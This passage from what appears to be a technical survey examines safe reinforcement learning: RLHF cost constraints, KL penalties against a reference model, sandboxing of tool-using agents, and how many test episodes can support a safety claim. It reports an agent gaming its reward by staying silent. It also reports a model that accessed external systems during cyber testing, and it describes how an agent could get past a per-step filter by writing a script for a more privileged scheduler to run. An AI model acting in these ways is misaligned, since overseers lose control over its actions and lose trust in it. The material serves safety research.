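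If the problem with an infinite penalty for overspending has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, the theorem guarantees that this policy stays within budget with probability one. It assumes that costs are never negative, since a harmless sentence could otherwise add to the remaining budget. It doesn't cover a search that samples a limited number of continuations and relies on a network that can be wrong.

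InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses within a budget of 10 on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and 100% of responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. About 9% of Alpaca's responses therefore broke a limit that should, in theory, almost surely hold. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) to future work.

### Safe exploration from human feedback

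Safe RLHF may try many policies that break the limit before finding one that meets it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy that produces responses during training to meet the limits. Its method uses no reward model and is "zeroth-order", which means it estimates gradients by changing the parameters slightly and asking people which response they prefer. The changed policies also produce responses, so they must be safe too.

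Let $V_r(\theta)$ be the expected helpfulness of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $V_i(\theta)$ its expected score on the $i$-th measure of harmlessness, which must be at least $b_i$. The method maximises

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta\sum_i \ln\big(V_i(\theta) - b_i\big).$$

The logarithm acts as a barrier. Its gradient gives the $i$-th measure a weight of $\eta/(V_i - b_i)$, which grows as the margin $V_i - b_i$ shrinks. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05.

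The algorithm starts each update by estimating the margins from yes-or-no judgements of whether responses are harmless enough. It subtracts an allowance for error, so an estimate of 0.05 with an allowance of 0.02 counts as 0.03 and the weight rises to 3.3. It then changes the parameters in many random directions, and people compare the old and new responses. Both responses in a pair use the same random seed, which reduces noise because they differ only where the two policies choose different tokens. Finally, the algorithm chooses a step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

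Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - T\delta$ over $T$ updates, every updated policy keeps a margin of at least $k\eta$ and every slightly changed policy keeps at least $k\eta/2$, where $k$ is a positive constant. They assume a known starting policy that meets every limit with some margin, judgements that follow a known statistical formula, and scores that change smoothly with the parameters. They also assume that, near a limit, some change of parameters improves all the nearly exhausted margins at once. The value of $k$ is at most 0.083 with one limit and about 0.00001 with three.

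The constraint is still an expected value, so the theorem guarantees only that every policy is harmless enough on average over prompts and responses. Each policy could give harmful answers to one prompt in ten and meet the constraint.

In the language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained an adapter with eight parameters. Two Beaver-7B models supplied scores for simulated human judgements. Over three runs of 300 updates with the barrier method, the smallest estimated margin of any updated policy was 0.025, and no exploratory policy broke the limit. A primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier as Safe RLHF does, broke the limit with 43.5% of its policies but reached a helpfulness score of 2.94, compared with 2.74 for the barrier method and 2.39 at the start.

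With the published batch sizes and one limit, each run used about 157 million simulated answers. The leading term in Chen and colleagues' bound on human queries is $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, and they emphasise that it doesn't depend on the number of parameters $d$. But the next term, $d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, is already over 3,000 times larger than the leading term at $d = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, and language models have billions of parameters.

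### The reference model as an imperfect expert

The KL term in RLHF works as an imitation constraint. The reference model has learned to predict human text, and penalising divergence from it is meant to keep the trained model close to what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint is unreliable because the reference model only predicts human behaviour.

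Suppose people never take an action, but the reference model is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1%. A trained model that also takes it 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the reference, but its divergence from people is infinite. A small KL divergence from the reference therefore does not guarantee a small one from the people it imitates.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify such small probabilities. If the reference gives a pattern of behaviour a probability $p$, always following that pattern adds $\ln(1/p)$ to the KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore allows the model to always follow a pattern that has a probability of 1 in 22,026 under the reference. Most of the divergence comes from the start of the text, because once the pattern has appeared, the reference predicts that it will continue.

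Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies this to an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any explanation of human behaviour, there is a slightly longer one in which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then pursue the agent's reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the second is 30 bits longer, the predictor must give it at least $2^{-30}$ of the weight of the first, and switching to that behaviour adds at most $30\ln 2 \approx 21$ nats to the agent's KL divergence from the predictor, however long the agent then runs. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

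They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The agent played a teacher, the same base model played a student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each 256-token conversation had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and each earned half the maximum reward. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was moderately successful in moving towards silence. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

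Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains such a silent teacher. If so, the 10-nat agent was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty messages, so a low KL divergence per token is not reassuring. The theorem requires the best-rewarded behaviour to be simple, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment doesn't show that this is generally true. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to earn enough reward.

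The earlier paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) suggests a more favourable view of the KL term. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is a Bayesian update with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. This explains why the term belongs in the objective, but it does not remove errors in the prior. With $\beta = 1$, a response with probability 1 in 22,026 under the reference policy becomes about as likely as all the others together if its reward is 10 higher than theirs.

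A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspects that odd behaviour with a low KL divergence would still look odd in a high-level summary, such as "The teacher never speaks". The commenter adds that someone would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use a cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in a set of plausible expert policies gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If three plausible policies give an action 1%, 0.1% and 0, their average is about 0.4%, but the cautious imitator gives 0, so the KL limit forbids the action. When the expert's real policy is in the set, a limit relative to this reference is at least as strict as one relative to the expert. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for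 a large language model.

A reference policy can also be too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that as the variance of a cloned policy's predictions approaches zero, the KL terms and gradients explode and training becomes unstable.

### Agents that use tools during training

An agent that can run commands or open network connections may do damage while it is still exploring, whereas a harmful answer in a training run does little damage if only a cost model processes it. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced tighter sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and tighter limits on network access and permissions in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI also paused its largest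 planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

These controls resemble safety filters, since they block actions whatever the policy proposes. Some requirements for such agents apply to single steps, but others depend on what happened earlier:

| Requirement | Type | What the filter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only approved servers | State-wise | The destination of each connection |
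| Never change files outside the project folder | State-wise | The location of each change |
| Send nothing out after reading confidential data | Trajectory-level | Whether the agent has read such data |
| Delete a database only after approval | Trajectory-level | Which approvals the agent has received |
| Never spend more than $100 on a task | Almost-sure budget | The amount spent so far |

A limit on average cost suits none of these, and checking only the present step isn't enough either. Suppose an agent writes a script into the project folder, and a scheduler with wider permissions runs it an hour later. The agent broke no rule when it wrote the file, but it made the violation unavoidable unless somebody intervened, like the car 24 m from the wall. To prevent this, a filter would have to predict what the script will do, or the designer would have to remove the scheduler's extra permissions.

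The experiments with RePO, HC-RLHF, InferenceGuard and the barrier method used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that only wrote text. They don't show that these methods work for much larger models that use tools. Sandboxes and permissions don't depend on the model's size, but a more capable agent may find gaps that a weaker one would miss.

A developer could set out the evidence for such controls in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run in which the agent uses tools, the argument has to cover every policy the agent tries. The developer also has to make it before the run starts, so it can't rely on tests of the final model.

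## Measuring whether a constraint holds

Test results are evidence that a constraint holds only if they measure what it limits. In the earlier landing example, policy A spent all 100 steps on the landing in 1% of episodes, and policy B spent one step there in every episode. Suppose also that A rolls 2 m onto the landing and B only 10 cm.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Requirement it can check |
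|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 1 | 1 | Limit on expected total cost |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 1% | 100% | Chance constraint |
| Largest violation | 2 m | 10 cm | Limit on severity at any step |
| Longest run of consecutive violations | 100 steps | 1 step | Limit on how long a violation may last |

A state-wise ban is harder to check. One violation disproves it, but episodes without violations can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. Later violations can also be larger than any seen in the test. If the $n$ test episodes are independent, the next episode exceeds their largest violation with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, but the test results don't show how large the new violation might be.

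The common benchmarks report the first measure in the table. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, is designed around budgets for expected total cost. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention in a newer benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained seven safe methods for 500 million steps with ten seeds (independent training runs), tested the final policies over 128 episodes and called a policy safe if its average cost stayed below 25. No method performed best on every task.

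Even for a cumulative limit, this measure doesn't exactly match the constraint. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with a discount factor but report undiscounted costs. A total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to only about 2.5 when discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$.

A mismatch can also arise when researchers keep a standard test so that they can compare results. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) presents a method that trains with state-wise information. It evaluates the method with the average-cost criterion of DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data, and acknowledges that the results don't measure state-wise safety. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and Li, 2023) presents a benchmark that lets researchers choose robots, tasks and constraint specifications, which makes it easier to fit the test to the requirement.

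### Low average costs and frequent violations

Wagner and colleagues reported both the average cost and the share of violation-free episodes for their 11 methods, and the two measures can diverge widely. The Lagrangian version of TRPO had average costs between 2.1 and 18 on the seven tasks, so it would meet the usual Safety-Gymnasium limit of 25 on all of them. But 11% to 67% of its episodes contained a violation, depending on the task. On the hopper's speed task, its average cost was 2.1 and 40% of episodes had violations.

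The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. The table shows three Lagrangian methods on the task where a car drives in a circle. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of episodes with a violation.

| Method | Average cost | Safe episodes | Average cost of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 18 | 81% | 95 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 22 | 86% | 157 |
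| PPO with a PID multiplier | 27 | 91% | 300 |

The PID version failed least often but had the highest average cost, because its failures were much more severe. Neither ranking is secure, because there were only five seeds and the share of safe episodes had a standard deviation of 12 to 26 percentage points between them.

On the swimmer's speed task, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87, about six times the 0.14 of CUP, a method that projects each policy update onto an estimated safe set. But SB-TRPO violated the limit in 2% of episodes, compared with 10% for CUP.

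### Rankings that depend on the threshold

Changing the cost limit used in training can reverse a ranking of algorithms even if the measure stays the same. Wagner and colleagues trained four methods with limits of 0 and 15 on the task where a point robot drives to goals. One of them, C-TRPO, is a variant of Constrained Policy Optimization with a barrier against unsafe updates. As before, every episode with a violation counts as zero return.

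| Method | Limit 0: safe episodes | Return | Limit 15: safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 66% | 1.2 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 86% | −1.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| RCPO | 85% | −0.01 | 71% | 1.0 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79% | 0.09 | 82% | −0.18 |

The order at a limit of 15 is the reverse of the order at 0. The first three methods earned more reward under the looser limit, while TRPO with a multiplier changed little. Differences of one to three points are within the noise, but TRPO's move from last place to a lead of 11 points is harder to attribute to chance.

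The same limit is also stricter on some tasks than on others. Wagner and colleagues estimate that an agent must incur a cost of around 17 to make progress in learning the hardest navigation tasks, but well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks. A limit of 25 is therefore very loose for a hopper.

Researchers don't agree on the limits either. For Safety-Gymnasium tasks in DSRL, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses a limit of 10, while *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20, 40 and 80. A policy with an average cost of 15 exceeds the first paper's limit but meets all three of the second's.

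### Counting violations during training

Evaluating safe exploration requires measuring costs during training as well as testing the final policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that exceed the cost limit and the average amount by which they exceed it. *CSPO* (2026) compares the average cost of each training round with the limit. It reports the share of rounds above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training, and how long a method takes to get back below the limit.

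*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) sums the excess across all rounds and replaces a negative total with zero. Cautious rounds can then cancel dangerous ones, as in the bound of Ding and colleagues, so the delivery robot's ten-round cycle has a total violation of zero. Checking that every policy stays within the limit requires either a sum of only the positive excesses, which is $0.9 - 0.09 = 0.81$ for the cycle, or the share of rounds above the limit, which is 10%.

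### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a fixed policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, independently. It completes $n$ episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A designer therefore needs 2,995 episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is at most 0.001. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million, which would be 5.7 years of continuous operation for a real robot doing one-minute runs. Any failure raises the number of episodes needed, because the upper bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two.

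Typical evaluations are much smaller. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures the share of episodes with any violation, which is the right measure for a chance constraint, but by default it uses only 100 episodes. Even if none of them had a violation, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 episodes, for which the figure is 2.3%. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested each trained policy in 40 episodes. Their 40 human demonstrations per task all had a cost of zero, but by the same rule even the human's failure rate could be up to 7%.

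A policy usually has to be much better than the requirement to pass such a test. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 completes 3,000 episodes without a failure only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.0001 does so 74% of the time.

Testing many policies and keeping one that passes also weakens the evidence. If 20 policies each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The designer should therefore choose the policy first and then test it on new episodes.

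A faster simulator makes large tests practical. Tomilin and colleagues report that training in CRAX is up to 200 times faster than in comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. However, the speed doesn't make the simulation more accurate.

### Bayesian verification

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, treat the probability $p_{\text{sat}}$ that an episode is safe as an unknown quantity with a distribution of its own. Before the test, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After $s$ safe episodes and $v$ episodes with a violation, the distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(s+1,\,v+1)$, and the confidence that the policy meets a required level $p_{\text{req}}$ is

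$$c_{\text{sat}} = \Pr\big(p_{\text{sat}} \ge p_{\text{req}} \mid s, v\big), \qquad \text{which equals } 1 - p_{\text{req}}^{\,n+1} \text{ after } n \text{ clean episodes.}$$

For $p_{\text{req}} = 0.999$ and 95% confidence, this takes 2,994 episodes without a violation, one fewer than the classical calculation gives. If one episode contains a violation, it takes about 4,740.

The procedure runs one episode at a time. It accepts the policy once confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement reaches a set level, and rejects it once confidence that it doesn't reaches the same level. When the requirement is strict, this rule rejects policies too early. Suppose the failure rate must be at most 0.001. The starting distribution gives a probability of 99.9% to failure rates above that limit, and one episode without a failure only lowers this to 99.8%. With a confidence level of 95%, the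 published pseudocode would therefore reject every policy after its first episode. At that confidence level, the same happens whenever the required probability of safety is above about 97.5%. A designer could set a minimum number of episodes, or start from a distribution that favours low failure rates, but would then have to justify that choice.

Stopping as soon as the result looks good also makes a bad policy more likely to pass. Suppose a policy's failure rate is just above 0.001. The designer accepts it after 2,995 episodes without a failure, but extends the test to about 4,740 episodes if there is one failure and to about 6,300 if there are two. The policy has about a 9% chance of passing, rather than 5%. The Bayesian 95% figure is an average over policies drawn from the starting distribution, so it doesn't limit the chance of accepting one particular bad policy. Fixing the number of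 episodes and permitted failures in advance avoids this problem.

### Making rare failures frequent in simulation

Importance sampling can estimate very small failure rates with far fewer episodes. The designer makes the disturbances that cause failures more common in the simulator and corrects for the change afterwards. Let $P(\tau)$ be the real probability of trajectory $\tau$ and $Q(\tau)$ its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated failure rate is

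$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\tau_i \text{ contains a violation})\,\frac{P(\tau_i)}{Q(\tau_i)}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot falls only if its wheels slip on all three tiles of the landing, and each slip has an independent probability of 0.01. The failure rate is one in a million. If the simulator raises the probability of a slip to 0.5, the robot falls in one episode out of eight, and each fall counts as $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$ of a failure. A thousand episodes give about 125 falls, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 8% (one standard error). Ordinary simulation would need about 140 million episodes for the same precision.

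The designer has to know the real probabilities. If slips actually have a probability of 0.02, the true failure rate is eight times the estimate. The altered simulator must also be able to produce every kind of failure. If people sometimes bump into the robot but the simulator contains no people, the estimate omits the resulting falls, however many episodes it uses.

Changing too many probabilities also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the designer also raises the probability of slipping on 100 tiles where slips are harmless. A typical run then has about 50 of these slips, which multiplies its weight by about $10^{-70}$. A thousand such runs would almost certainly give an estimate close to zero, although the robot is as likely to fall as before. The designer therefore has to know roughly how failures happen before using the method.

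### What more episodes cannot reveal

All these calculations assume that the test resembles deployment. Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of days and the robot fails in 20% of its runs on those days but never on dry ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, yet 3,000 runs without a failure on dry days would suggest a rate of at most 0.1%.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under conditions that differ from training. In the navigation tasks, goals and obstacles are near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. In the running tasks, the agent is tested on speed limits it has not met before. Such tests cover only the changes that their designers thought of. The paper also measures separately how often each method exceeds its budget and by how much.

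A test also can't detect a mistake in the definition of a violation. Belzner and Wirsing's procedure, for example, counts an episode as safe exactly when its total cost is zero. If the designer forgot to include a glass door in the unsafe set, the robot can break the door in every episode and still pass. A test can also miss violations that happen between checks. If the checks are a tenth of a second apart, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m from one to the next and could clip a post in between. If an episode ends when the car is 24 m from the wall at that speed, the test records no violation, although a crash is already unavoidable.

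Failures that occur together make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 3,000 clean runs come from 30 days with 100 runs each, and failures depend on the day, the test contains only 30 independent observations. Up to 9.5% of days could still be dangerous.

Safety can also vary widely between training runs. On the hopper task, TRPO with a multiplier averaged 60% safe episodes, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points between seeds. This suggests that about three of the five policies almost always obeyed the speed limit and the other two almost never did. A designer who tests one policy therefore learns little about the next one the same algorithm produces. Even if all five had been perfectly safe, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe policy.

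The harm from a given failure rate also depends on whether failures are correlated. Suppose each of 1,000 identical robots fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails per day. If they all have the same cause, such as a faulty software update, the whole fleet may work for years and then fail on the same day.
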